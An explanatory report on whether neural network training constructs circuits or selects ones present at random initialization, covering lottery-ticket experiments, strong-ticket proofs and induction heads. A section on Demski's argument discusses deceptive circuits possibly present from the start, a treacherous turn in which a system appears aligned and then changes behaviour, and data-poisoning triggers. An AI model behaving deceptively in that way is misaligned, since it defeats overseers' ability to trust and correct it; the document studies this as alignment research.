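# Do neural networks build circuits during training or uncover ones already there? The evidence from studies of circuit formation

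## The question, and why it matters for arguments about AI alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its input, such as a text or an image, is represented as a list of numbers. The network multiplies those numbers by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. It repeats this through a series of layers to produce an output. Before training, a program sets the weights to random values, called the network's initialization. The number that determines these random values is the seed. Training then changes the weights by gradient descent. The program measures the network's error (the loss) on a batch of examples, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers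 it. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Because the batches are random samples of the data, this method is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

After many thousands of these steps, the network can classify photographs or continue a sentence, and researchers who study its internals can sometimes work out how. They find circuits, which are sets of weights or components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some are tiny, such as a detector for edges in an image, while others span several layers.

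There are two views of where circuits come from. On the selection view, a large random network already contains many circuits by chance, and training mainly strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. On the construction view, training assembles circuits that were not there before. The selection view has spread well beyond the research literature. TDWI's *A surprising theory about neural network efficiency* (2026), an explainer for people who work with data, describes training as developing parts that were predisposed to the task from the start, rather than building a representation from scratch.

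Whether training builds circuits or uncovers them matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that the data affects behaviour indirectly, through the internal structure that emerges in training. If much of that structure comes instead from the network's random initial weights, developers who control the data have less control over behaviour than they might think.

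### An example: the induction circuit

The circuit discussed most often in this debate is found in language models. These models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. At first, each vector encodes only the token and its position. Each layer then adds information to the vector.

Attention heads bring in some of that information from other positions. A head computes a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, from the vector x_i at position i, and a key, k_j = W_K x_j, from the vector at each position j up to and including i. W_Q and W_K are matrices of weights. The product q_i · k_j is a score for how well the query matches the key. The head converts these scores into proportions that add up to one, which determine how much it reads from each position. It then blends the vectors in those proportions,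 multiplies the blend by another weight matrix, and copies the result into position i. This last matrix determines what information the head copies.

A reader who sees "Ada Byron wrote letters and Ada" would guess that "Byron" comes next. If each word is one token, the general pattern is A B ... A, and the right prediction is B, whatever A and B are. A model could get this right even if the surname never appeared in its training data, because it appears earlier in the text.

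A single head in the first layer can't do this for arbitrary tokens. The prediction happens at position 6, where the vector encodes "Ada". A head that attends to matching tokens will find "Ada" at position 1, and copying from there gives "Ada" again. The head needs to read from position 2, but the vector there encodes only "Byron" and its position, with nothing to connect it to "Ada". The weights could store the pair Ada–Byron, but memorizing that pair wouldn't help with the next unfamiliar name.

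Two heads in different layers solve the problem:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head makes every position read from the position just before it and copies that token's identity across. The vector at position 2 now encodes "Byron, preceded by Ada". The one at position 6 encodes "Ada, preceded by and".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at position 6 forms its query from "Ada" and compares it with the "preceded by" part of every earlier vector. The match is at position 2. The head copies "Byron" from there, and the output layer turns this into a prediction.

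The induction head must be in a later layer than the previous-token head, because all heads in one layer run in parallel and read the vectors as they stood when the layer began. If both heads were in the same layer, the induction head would read position 2 before the "preceded by Ada" information had arrived there.

Neither head does this job without the other, which makes their origin hard to explain. Gradient descent only makes changes that immediately lower the loss, so it isn't obvious what would cause the first one to form. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a survey post from the AI alignment community, relays an answer in line with the selection view. Suppose some head in the random network happens to spread its attention evenly over earlier tokens. That would make a crude induction head slightly useful, and gradient descent could refine the pair from there. The post adds that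 this explanation needs the lottery ticket conjecture, and that the lottery ticket hypothesis alone is not enough. People often confuse these two claims.

### What the lottery ticket hypothesis claims

The hypothesis came out of work on pruning, which means deleting most of a trained network's weights to reduce the computation needed to run it. Networks often keep their accuracy with over 90% of their weights gone, but the pruned networks are hard to train from the start. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception. They trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values, and trained the network again. It learned well, but when they gave the same connections new random starting values, it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

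The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from its own starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. This subnetwork is called the winning ticket because its connections and starting weights happen to work well together. A subnetwork is what remains after setting some weights to zero, and a mask specifies which weights stay. A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, so a toy network with 300 weights has about 10^90.

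In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, Frankle describes the result as one about small vision networks. According to the project's page at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the winning subnetworks in larger networks existed early in training but not at initialization, so "from the very start" isn't literally true of them.

The lottery ticket conjecture is the stronger claim that SGD, when it trains the *full* network, seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights, and that big networks are easier to train because they have more subnetworks and so a better chance of containing a winner. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review on the forum LessWrong, points out that Frankle and Carbin explicitly said their paper did not test this directly. The review also notes that much of the literature calls both claims "the lottery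 ticket hypothesis", and it follows the same usage.

The lottery ticket experiment shows that a certain subnetwork could have learned the task alone, but not that the full network learned the task by training that subnetwork. In the full network, all the other weights affected the same neurons throughout training, so the surviving weights may have ended up with quite different values from those they reach alone. A commenter raised this objection to John Wentworth's post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), which opens with a popular summary by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to that summary, some subnetwork is "already decent at the task" at initialization, and training reinforces it while damping the others.

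This third claim is stronger than the hypothesis, which requires only that the winning ticket be good at *learning*. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* accepts the summary with qualifications, based on experiments with masks on untrained networks. "Decent" there might mean better than chance but worse than a simple linear classifier, and training changes such a subnetwork a great deal besides reinforcing it.

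### Three meanings of "already there"

A circuit can be "already there" in a random network in at least three senses. It may be a strong ticket, which works without any weight training once a mask has removed everything else. It may be a winning ticket, a subnetwork that is useless at first but trains well alone from its starting values. Or it may have what this report calls an initial advantage, meaning that the starting weights make it more likely to form than its rivals, although none of these circuits works yet.

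These claims lead to different predictions. The table compares them with the plain construction view, in which the starting weights do not favour any of the possible circuits. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.

| Sense | Early checkpoints | Changing the random seed | Freezing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ticket | Some mask yields a working circuit at step 0 | Any large enough network has one, in a different place for each seed | With every weight frozen, choosing a mask is enough to solve the task |
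| Winning ticket | The masked subnetwork fails at step 0 but learns well from there | The same mask with redrawn starting values learns worse | With the other weights held at zero the ticket still learns; with its own weights frozen it does not |
| Initial advantage | No circuit works, but some measurable feature of the weights predicts which one will | The winner changes with the seed, and repeats with the same seed even if the data come in another order | Freezing everything gives nothing; holding back the favoured component lets a rival win |
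| Construction, no advantage | No circuit works, and nothing in the weights predicts the winner | The winner varies, but no more than it does when only the order of the data changes | Freezing everything gives nothing; holding back one component has no special effect on which rival wins |

Some of the evidence people cite in this debate doesn't distinguish between these rows. If a circuit turns up in a different place for each seed, that fits the first three equally well. If saved checkpoints show a circuit forming gradually over thousands of steps, that counts against the view that training just uncovers a finished mechanism, but it is compatible with a winning ticket or a circuit with a head start, since both also need training.

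The strong-ticket sense is also ambiguous, because it depends on what it means for a network to contain something. Wentworth wrote that he doubted whether today's networks contain dog-recognizing subcircuits at initialization, since "modern neural networks are big, but not that big". Readers objected in the comments, and they and Wentworth turned out to mean different things by "contain".

The doubt makes most sense if "contain" means that some neuron responds to dogs before any training. The argument for it is that there are far more possible functions than neurons. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns, and so 2^1,024 different yes-or-no functions, a number with more than 300 digits. A network with a billion neurons can match at most a billion of these. Dog detectors may be less arbitrary than most functions, but not by enough to close a gap of that size. The odds are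 much better for something as small as an edge detector, and the same comment allows that some neurons may well act as edge detectors from the beginning.

A mask picks out a subnetwork by removing the other connections, and the number of possible subnetworks also grows exponentially with the size of the network. One commenter thought this was enough to offset the number of possible circuits, so that a network only moderately larger than a circuit would contain it. Mathematicians have proved theorems to that effect. But a dog-detecting circuit that exists only under a mask does not respond to dogs while the rest of the network is connected to it. Its neurons receive many other inputs, so their activity has little to do with dogs, and gradient descent gets no signal to strengthen them.

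In a thought experiment from the same thread, each pair of nodes in a network is joined by several connections, with strengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Keeping only some of these connections can produce any total strength. For example, the 8, the 4 and the 1 add up to 13. The right mask, or choice of which connections to keep, can therefore turn this network into any circuit with that number of nodes. It seems wrong to conclude that the network had anything useful in it to begin with, because all the information is in the mask.

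Some participants also did not accept a single responsive neuron as the right standard. If no one neuron detects dogs but some weighted sum of neurons does, gradient descent could find that sum easily. A sensible standard must lie somewhere between one neuron and an arbitrary mask, but the participants did not settle where from first principles. For the conjecture, the important question is what gradient descent can detect and use, which is separate from whether a mask exists.

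### Wentworth's linear variant

Wentworth had his own proposal for the line, which does away with subnetworks altogether. Write the network as f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ the list of all its weights. Training looks for a θ such that f(x, θ) gives the correct output for every example. It starts from the random weights θ₀ and arrives at θ₀ + Δθ. If the change Δθ is small, then a linear approximation holds:

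f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the change to the weights, though it can be arbitrarily complicated in x. Suppose a toy network has one weight, f(x, w) = sin(wx), and starts at w = 1. The derivative with respect to w is then x cos(x), so the approximation is sin(x) + Δw · x cos(x). It can produce only sin(x) plus a multiple of x cos(x), and the random starting weight determines this set of functions. A real network has billions of weights, and each contributes a function to the sum.

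Wentworth calls the set of all such functions the parameter tangent space, and his lottery tickets are the functions in it. Each training example gives an equation that Δθ must satisfy. A large network has far more weights than there are equations, so many tickets fit the data perfectly, and training in effect picks one of them at random. He bases this last step on work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared trained networks with certain Bayesian models. He admits that the picture leaves some things out, including that tickets do not all have exactly the same weight in the random choice.

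The scheme depends on the empirical premise that in very large networks the weights move so little during training that the linear approximation stays good to the end. If so, the many steps of gradient descent add up to the solution of one large set of linear equations, and training only selects from the functions already available at initialization. A network that learns modular addition can be used to test that premise.

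Even if the claim holds, "already there" now means very little. The untrained network computes only f(x, θ₀). The other tickets are functions it would compute after a particular change to its weights. By that standard, a statistician about to fit a straight line to some data already has the answer, because the formula y = a + bx covers every straight line. All that remains is the claim that training can't reach a function outside the set of tickets.

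### The argument about deception

Two days after Wentworth's post, Abram Demski wrote in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that random networks already contain deceptive agents or, a little less dramatically, that deceptive circuits are present when training begins. He was writing about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designers trained it for. He was worried about a treacherous turn, in which a system appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour.

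The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Let T be the training that the developers actually carry out.
2. Someone clever enough could devise another training regime, T′, which produces nearly or exactly the same behaviour on the examples in T but adds malign behaviour on some different inputs.
3. If training works by selecting tickets, then the ticket that makes T′ succeed must be in the network at initialization. It is therefore also there when the developers train on T.
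4. On T, that ticket scores as well as its benign rivals. Training on T has no reason to reject it, and might pick it.

The conclusion is that a developer who trains only on T could end up with a network that behaves as if trained on T′.

The second premise is the safest. Demski thought that people were already studying something of the kind, and a commenter cited work on data poisoning attacks, in which an attacker slips doctored examples into the training set so that the model behaves normally except when a chosen trigger appears. The argument depends most on the third premise, and Demski was ambivalent about it. He first devised the argument as a refutation of one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, because he found the conclusion silly. The mere existence of T′ hadn't seemed to him a sufficient reason to expect treachery from T, but he was less sure of that by the time he wrote the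 post.

If the argument works, it weakens safety proposals structured like a proof by induction: the network is not deceptive at the start, each step of training keeps it that way, so it is not deceptive at the end. Most of the effort goes into showing that training keeps the network non-deceptive. The claim about the start tends to rest on the assumption that random weights won't be actively deceptive, an assumption Demski wanted to question.

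A reader raised two objections under the post. The first was that the deceptive ticket might be there from the beginning but outnumbered. If a network's behaviour is a blend of many tickets and most of them are benign, the reader argued, the blend is benign too, even if a few deceptive ones score well. Demski replied that this could be a fine way to secure the starting point, "if the math works out" for the particular safety argument, but nobody in the exchange supplied the math.

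*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* quotes an opposing version of the argument from a comment by "Daniel", presumably Kokotajlo, whose other posts it discusses under the same first name. Daniel argues that, on the tangent-space picture, training throws away every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks one of the rest at random. He expects deception because deceptive agents that score well should outnumber aligned agents that score well. The two sides make opposite guesses about the same ratio, and neither gives a way to measure it. A raw count wouldn't settle the matter, because tickets differ in weight, as Wentworth had conceded. The outcome depends on how likely training is to land on the deceptive tickets, and that probability could be tiny even if they are very numerous.

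The reader's second objection is to the third premise. Perhaps the ticket that makes T′ work is not deceptive at initialization and becomes deceptive through T′. The reader compared this to brainwashing. Someone could in principle brainwash you into turning violent at the sound of a codeword while you behaved normally the rest of the time. The "ticket" for this is present in you now, but it is just you, not yet brainwashed. Demski agreed that this fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would relieve the worry, but he thought it fit the tangent-space version less well.

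He seems right on both counts. A winning ticket is a subnetwork that learns well, and what it learns depends on its training data, so if it becomes malign under T′, that tells us little about what it would become under T. In the tangent-space version, a ticket is a complete function whose behaviour is fixed on every input. If training on T′ leads to a function that also fits T perfectly, then that function is among the possible solutions when training on T, even without any exposure to the malign examples.

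But this is also the weakest sense of "already there". In another discussion of Demski's post, someone remarked that a rock contains many deceptive agents in the same sense, since one could find some by interpreting the rock generously enough as a mixture of computations. A deceptive function in the tangent space is a possible outcome of training, but it does not run in the untrained network and can't influence the training. It is still a reason for concern because training could produce it, but the safety proof's starting point, that the initial network does not deceive anyone, more or less holds.

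In another exchange under the post, one commenter doubted that a trace of deception at the start would matter much. On the usual account, deception entrenches itself because a model already good at deceiving would score worse if it became slightly more honest, so gradient descent pushes it towards more deception. The commenter compared a model that is bad at deceiving to friends who are such terrible liars that lying isn't worth the trouble. Some small changes would probably reduce such a model's loss without making it more deceptive, and might even make it less so. Demski accepted this, but answered that safety methods will differ in how much initial deception they tolerate, and that anyone who makes this kind of argument has to say how much.

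On this view, the danger depends on how complete the deceptive circuit is when training begins. A fully working circuit that gradient descent can detect and use would be alarming. A subnetwork that could learn to deceive if the data rewarded it is a much more familiar problem, which developers can hope to handle through the training data.

A commenter on *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, explaining the tangent-space version, suggests that there is a family of lottery-ticket hypotheses, which differ in what the tickets are. The tickets may be subnetworks, functions in the tangent space, or even all possible computer programs, as in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives more weight to the programs that fit the data so far. In all these versions, learning raises the weight of some models and lowers that of others, "as opposed to constructing a model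 incrementally". For the commenter, this is the property that matters for inner alignment, because if learning selects among existing models, deceptive optimizers are "there from the start". Biological evolution, by contrast, took a very long time to build anything that acts like an agent. A slow process like that has intermediate stages, and an observer could in principle notice them and step in.

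## What pruned and frozen random networks can already do

The best evidence for the selection view comes from experiments that restrict what training can change. Researchers delete most of a network's weights, or freeze some of them at their random starting values, and measure what the network can still do. It can often do a surprising amount. One network classifies photographs fairly well although nobody has adjusted any of its weights. But in almost all of these experiments, researchers used training to choose which weights to delete.

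### Train, prune, rewind, retrain

To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin trained a network, pruned it, rewound the surviving weights (set them back to their starting values) and retrained them. They got the smallest tickets by repeating this cycle many times and pruning a little in each round.

Their first test case was Lenet, a network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each round of pruning deleted 20% of the remaining weights, so seven rounds left 21% of the network. At first, pruning improved the network. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest loss on held-out digits 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's. The advantage had disappeared by 3.6%, when fewer than 10,000 weights remained.

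The control experiment kept the mask but drew new random values for the surviving weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, the original ticket learned 2.51 times as fast as these re-randomised copies and was half a percentage point more accurate, a fair margin when Lenet gets about 98% right. The copies fell below the full network's accuracy at about that level of pruning, while the original tickets didn't until only 2.9% of the weights remained. At 21%, the copies still fitted their training data perfectly but generalised less well to new digits.

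So the pattern of connections can't explain the result by itself, although it sometimes helps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, re-randomised versions of two image networks kept or improved their accuracy at moderate levels of pruning.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tried to find out what was special about the original starting values. They kept the mask and replaced the values with new random numbers, the old values shuffled among the surviving weights, or a single constant size for every weight in a layer. All three replacements did worse than the original ticket, but improved when each new value had the same sign as the one it replaced. With the right signs, even the constant did about as well as the original. In these small networks, the advantage of the original starting values came mostly from their signs.

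Zhou and colleagues also asked why deleting the small weights works so well. Freezing those weights at their random starting values usually gave worse results than setting them to zero, which suggests that the value zero matters and that pruning does more than remove unimportant weights. They got good results by setting a weight to zero if it had moved towards zero during training, and otherwise leaving it at its starting value. They concluded that masking is a kind of training, because it moves many weights in the direction that gradient descent was taking them. A ticket rewound to its original random weights therefore still contains some of what the first training run learned, in the positions of its zeros.

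### Why larger networks had to rewind to a later step

The procedure failed on larger networks under standard training settings. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) got it working by rewinding the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began, rather than to their initial values. For VGG19, an image network with 20 million weights, rewinding to a point later than step 100 of 112,000 brought little further benefit. The method also worked on ResNet-50, a standard classifier for ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes), which lost about one percentage point of accuracy with 89% of its weights removed.

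In a follow-up, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measured how much accuracy pruned networks lost when rewound to step zero. A pruned ResNet-50 retrained from its original starting values reached 73.7% accuracy, against about 76% for the full network. With new random values it reached 73.4%, so the original values gave almost no advantage. Results were similar for Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, and for two CIFAR-10 networks under standard settings.

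They traced the problem to the random order of the training data. To test a network at step k, they made two copies of it and trained both to the end on the same data in different orders. They then blended the two sets of final weights, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for values of α between 0 and 1, and measured the error of each blend. They call the network stable if the error stays flat across these values, which means that both copies reached the same low-error region and the order of the data made little difference.

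At step zero, only LeNet was stable. In every other network, the two copies landed in separate regions, and the worst blends between them did no better than guessing. ResNet-20, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, became stable 3% of the way through training, and ResNet-50 after 20%. The pruned networks became stable earlier, between 0.8% and 5.5% of the way through. At these extreme levels of pruning, the pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when rewound to a point where they were stable.

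This suggests why rewinding to step zero fails. A mask suits the solution found by the training run that produced it. If the surviving weights are reset to their initial values, training may lead to a different solution, for which the mask is no better than an arbitrary one. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* gives much the same explanation, but makes it conditional on the link between stability and accuracy being causal.

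This seriously qualifies the selection view. The starting weights of ResNet-50 did not determine which region training would end in, and a subnetwork that could train alone appeared only after about five passes through the data. Five passes are a small part of the whole run, but in that time the network processes more than six million images, counting repeats. Frankle and colleagues stopped calling such subnetworks "winning tickets" because their weights are no longer random, and called them "matching" instead.

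The failure at step zero also depends on the training method. Frankle and Carbin had already found tickets in deeper networks by using a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step) or by raising the rate gradually. Maene, Li and Moens (2021) showed in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning* that large networks can be rewound all the way to initialization if the training method is stable in the sense above. But in their other experiments, the tickets seemed simply to retrain to the same regions as the full network's solution, which counts against reading the result as a discovery about random networks. Maene and colleagues infer that nobody could have found these tickets without training the full network first.

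### Carrying a mask to another network

If a mask stores part of one network's solution, it might also be useful to another network. In Frankle and Carbin's control, masks did badly with new random weights, which seems to rule this out. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, suspected that part of the problem was just how the neurons were labelled.

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, does not change the function a network computes, so two networks trained from different seeds may contain much the same neurons in different places. A neuron that responds to vertical stripes might be number 12 in one network and number 57 in the other. A mask that keeps neuron 12's important connections in the first network would then keep the wrong ones in the second.

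To test this, Adnan and colleagues trained networks A and B in full from different seeds, and pruned A to get a mask. They paired A's neurons with B's layer by layer, so that paired neurons responded as similarly as possible to the training images. They rearranged the mask to match this pairing, applied it to B's weights from an early point in training, and trained B again with only the connections the mask kept.

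This recovered part of the lost accuracy. The table gives test accuracies with 90% of the weights deleted. "Epoch 25" means that the weights went back to the values they had after 25 passes through the data.

| Network and starting point | Original ticket | Rearranged mask, new seed | Unchanged mask, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, step zero | 89.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, epoch 25 | 91.4% | 90.0% | 88.8% |
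| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, epoch 25 | 70.7% | 66.4% | 64.8% |

The rearranged mask worked better in wider networks. In a ResNet-20 with layers 16 times the usual width and 97% of its weights deleted, it came within 0.3 points of the original ticket. Adnan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the matching method, which finds only approximate pairings and works better in wide networks.

The result makes it seem less likely that a winning ticket is a fluke of one seed. Networks with different starting weights can support a similar sparse structure once their neurons are matched up. But at step zero the rearrangement made almost no difference, and finding the matching required trained networks. The experiment directly shows only that two training runs end up with similar neurons. That could happen because both random networks already contained rough versions of those neurons, or because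 training on the data formed them in both networks.

Adnan and colleagues also give some support to Maene's suspicion about retraining. They trained one ticket five times with the data in different orders, and the five networks' predictions differed on only about 3.5% of test examples. Sparse networks pruned independently from different seeds differed on 9.3%. Retraining a ticket seems mostly to recover the solution that the mask came from.

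### Masks on networks that nobody has trained

A winning ticket still has to learn its task, but Zhou and colleagues measured how accurate one was before it was trained. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, the same as guessing. Applying a mask from Frankle and Carbin's procedure to the untrained weights, with no other changes, raised accuracy to nearly 40%.

They then searched for good masks directly. They gave each weight a probability of surviving and used gradient descent to adjust the probabilities while the weights stayed frozen. Scaling up the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones also helped. The resulting subnetworks are strong tickets. The best reached 97.8% on MNIST and 76.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for ordinary training.

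Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet with an algorithm called edge-popup. It gives every weight a score, and in each layer the network uses only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 30%. The weights never change, but the scores do. If w is the weight from neuron u to neuron v, its score s changes after each batch of examples as follows:

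s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

Here L is the loss, I is the total input to neuron v, Z is the output of neuron u, and α is the step size. If a larger input to v would lower the loss, and the connection from u to v increases that input, the connection's score rises. A discarded connection can therefore come back into use.

Edge-popup selected 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a random Wide ResNet-50. Using only those random weights, the network classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, is equally accurate. The Wide ResNet-50 reaches a higher accuracy of 78.1% when all 69 million weights are trained in the ordinary way.

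How the random weights were drawn mattered a good deal. In the network that reached 73.3%, all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. With weights drawn from the usual bell curve, the result was 68%.

Performance also depended on the share of weights kept, and was best between 30% and 70%. If the mask keeps nearly all the weights, the output is still random, and if it keeps very few, not enough remain for the network to perform well. Ramanujan and colleagues note that there are more ways to choose half of a set than any other fraction, so keeping about half the weights gives the most subnetworks to choose from.

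### Why good masks have to exist

The number of possible choices explains why strong tickets exist. Given 20 random numbers between −1 and 1, each can be in a subset or out of it, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Most of their sums fall within a few units of zero, so they are packed close together. For any target in that range, such as 0.7314, some subset will usually add up to it with an error of less than 0.00001. With only ten numbers, there are 1,024 subsets and the error is more like 0.001. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets and roughly halves the error.

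In a network, the target is the weight to be imitated, and each random number is the product of the two random weights along a path through a wide layer. The path multiplies its signal by that product. If the mask keeps several paths between the same two points, their contributions add up. With enough paths to choose from, some selection will imitate nearly any single weight, and repeating this for every weight imitates a whole network.

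Malach, Yehudai and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), using a less efficient construction. The proof covers networks that replace negative values with zero. For any such target network whose weights are not too large, a random network with twice as many layers and enough width almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. The subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

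Their construction searches for individual paths that happen to have about the right strength. The chance that a random path is good enough is proportional to ε/d, where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of inputs, so the network needs many more than d/ε candidates. Halving the error doubles that number. Pensia and colleagues (2020) improved on this by adding several paths together, as in the example with 20 numbers. The required width then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so halving the error requires a fixed number of extra candidates.

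*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the separate argument that attention needed because it multiplies queries by keys. An attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so only the product has to resemble the target's. Two random matrices multiplied together work like a two-layer network, and a mask can shape their product by choosing among many paths. The same method works for the pair of matrices that determine what a head copies. For a fixed error, a random attention layer with d inputs and H heads needs an internal width of order d · log(H · d^(3/2)) to contain a good approximation of any attention layer of the same kind.

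The proof extends to whole transformers, provided they lack the normalization layers that practical models use to keep their vectors at a standard size. Otsuka and colleagues also tested the prediction on a small artificial task and found that the error shrank roughly as 0.8 · e^(−0.06n), where n is the internal width, so about 38 extra dimensions cut the error to a tenth. They then ran edge-popup on random networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When they enlarged the random query and key weights as their theory suggested, the masked networks came closer to the performance of trained ones.

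The theorem covers the previous-token head and the induction head because both are attention heads. A wide enough random transformer of this type therefore contains a masked version of the induction circuit. But the theorem holds for every target, so the same transformer also contains masked circuits that look up the wrong token or copy whatever came five words earlier. The induction circuit's presence in the random network can't explain why a trained model has that circuit instead of a useless one.

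### Choosing a mask is a form of training

The explanation must lie in the choice of mask, as in the thought experiment with connections of strength 1, 2, 4 and 8. Picking a subset of 20 random numbers takes 20 yes-or-no decisions, or 20 bits of information, which is about enough to specify a number to one part in a million.

The same goes for real networks. Specifying which 30% of the 69 million weights in a Wide ResNet-50 to keep takes about 60 million bits. Edge-popup derives those bits from labelled photographs, over 100 passes through the data. Its update rule is also closely related to the one in ordinary training, which changes a weight w by −α · (∂L/∂I) · Z. Edge-popup multiplies this amount by w and applies the result to the weight's score, so it is gradient descent restricted to changing scores rather than weights.

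*Slot Machines* (2021) tests a method that falls between choosing a mask and training weights. Each connection gets K fixed random values, and training picks one of them. With two values per connection, a LeNet reached 97.0% on MNIST, and with eight it reached 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network with eight values per connection did better than the same network after ordinary training. As K grows, training can pick a value close to any weight, so the method becomes nearly the same as adjusting the weights directly. When K is large, it would be odd to say that the finished network had been there from the start.

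Malach and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their proof, though they put it in favour of pruning. They write that pruning a random network is in principle as strong as optimizing its weights, but it is also as hard. Finding the best mask is computationally intractable in general, because a fast method for doing so would also give a fast way to train small networks optimally, and researchers have good reason to think that none exists. Mask searches can still work in practice, just as training does, but a proof that a good mask exists leaves most of the work, finding the mask, still to be done.

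The proofs also depend on deleting individual connections. Malach and colleagues showed that deleting whole neurons is much weaker. In a network with one hidden layer, it can do no more than training the output weights on top of fixed random neurons, which can't efficiently imitate even a single well-chosen neuron when there are many inputs. This supports Wentworth's doubt about ready-made dog detectors.

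### Transformers with frozen random parts

Other experiments freeze parts of a transformer and train the rest, which makes it easier to separate what was learned from what was already there. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) combined freezing with pruning to build a translation model from a single layer of random weights. They reused those weights in every layer and gave each layer a different mask, so the layers differed only in their masks. The model scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two translation benchmarks in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100.

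Shen and colleagues got higher scores, 34.14 and 25.24, by adding a pretrained embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a vector. They report these scores as 98% and 92% of what trained transformers achieve. On the same scale, the scores without the pretrained embeddings come to about 85% and 63%. So on the second benchmark, a substantial part of the success came from the pretrained embeddings rather than the masked random weights.

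In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) used no masks. They froze all the internal layers, including the attention heads, at random values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, which turns the final vectors into predictions. According to a summary by Otsuka and colleagues, these random transformers solve toy tasks with high accuracy as their vectors get longer. The tasks included modular addition and looking up an item from earlier in the input.

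This is better evidence for the selection view than a mask, because the frozen heads did the lookup with random weights that training could not change. The model learned only to represent each token as a vector that those heads could use. But these vectors can hold a lot of learned information. With 100 tokens and 1,000 numbers per vector, the embedding table alone has 100,000 trainable numbers. Accuracy depends on the length of the vectors, which is consistent with both a richer supply of random circuits and more room for learning.

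In *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, Dong and colleagues (2025) froze the query and key matrices at random values and trained the rest of the transformer. Induction heads still formed. They did not form in a second model, in which each head read from each position in fixed, random proportions regardless of the input. That model also did worse on tasks that involve retrieving something from the input.

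An induction head can match tokens with random, frozen query and key matrices because training can still change the vectors those matrices act on. In the example "Ada Byron wrote letters and Ada", the head at position 6 forms the query W_Q x₆, which is an arbitrary vector because W_Q is random. To find "Byron", the head needs the key at position 2, W_K x₂, to point in a similar direction. Training can't change W_K, but it can change how the previous-token head writes the information "preceded by Ada" into x₂. It only has to find a form that W_K turns into a matching key.

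The experiment therefore shows that training doesn't have to build every part of an induction circuit. But it provides no evidence that the random weights already contained a finished one, since the frozen matrices matched nothing in particular before training.

### From having a good subnetwork to using it

Strong tickets are only limited evidence for the lottery ticket conjecture, because ordinary training leaves all the connections on. The rest of the network then obscures a strong ticket's output, as it does with the masked dog detector, and gradient descent has no signal to strengthen the ticket.

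Masks from ordinary training are more relevant, because they record what gradient descent did to the full network. Of the masks Zhou and colleagues derived from a trained network, the best kept weights that ended up large and still had their original sign. Applying this mask to the untrained weights gave 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Many of the connections that training relied on had therefore started with a helpful sign, and together they could already do part of the task. This is consistent with training favouring connections that are already useful at the start. But ordinary training brings the same kind of network to 78% on CIFAR-10, so most of the improvement there came from changing the weights.

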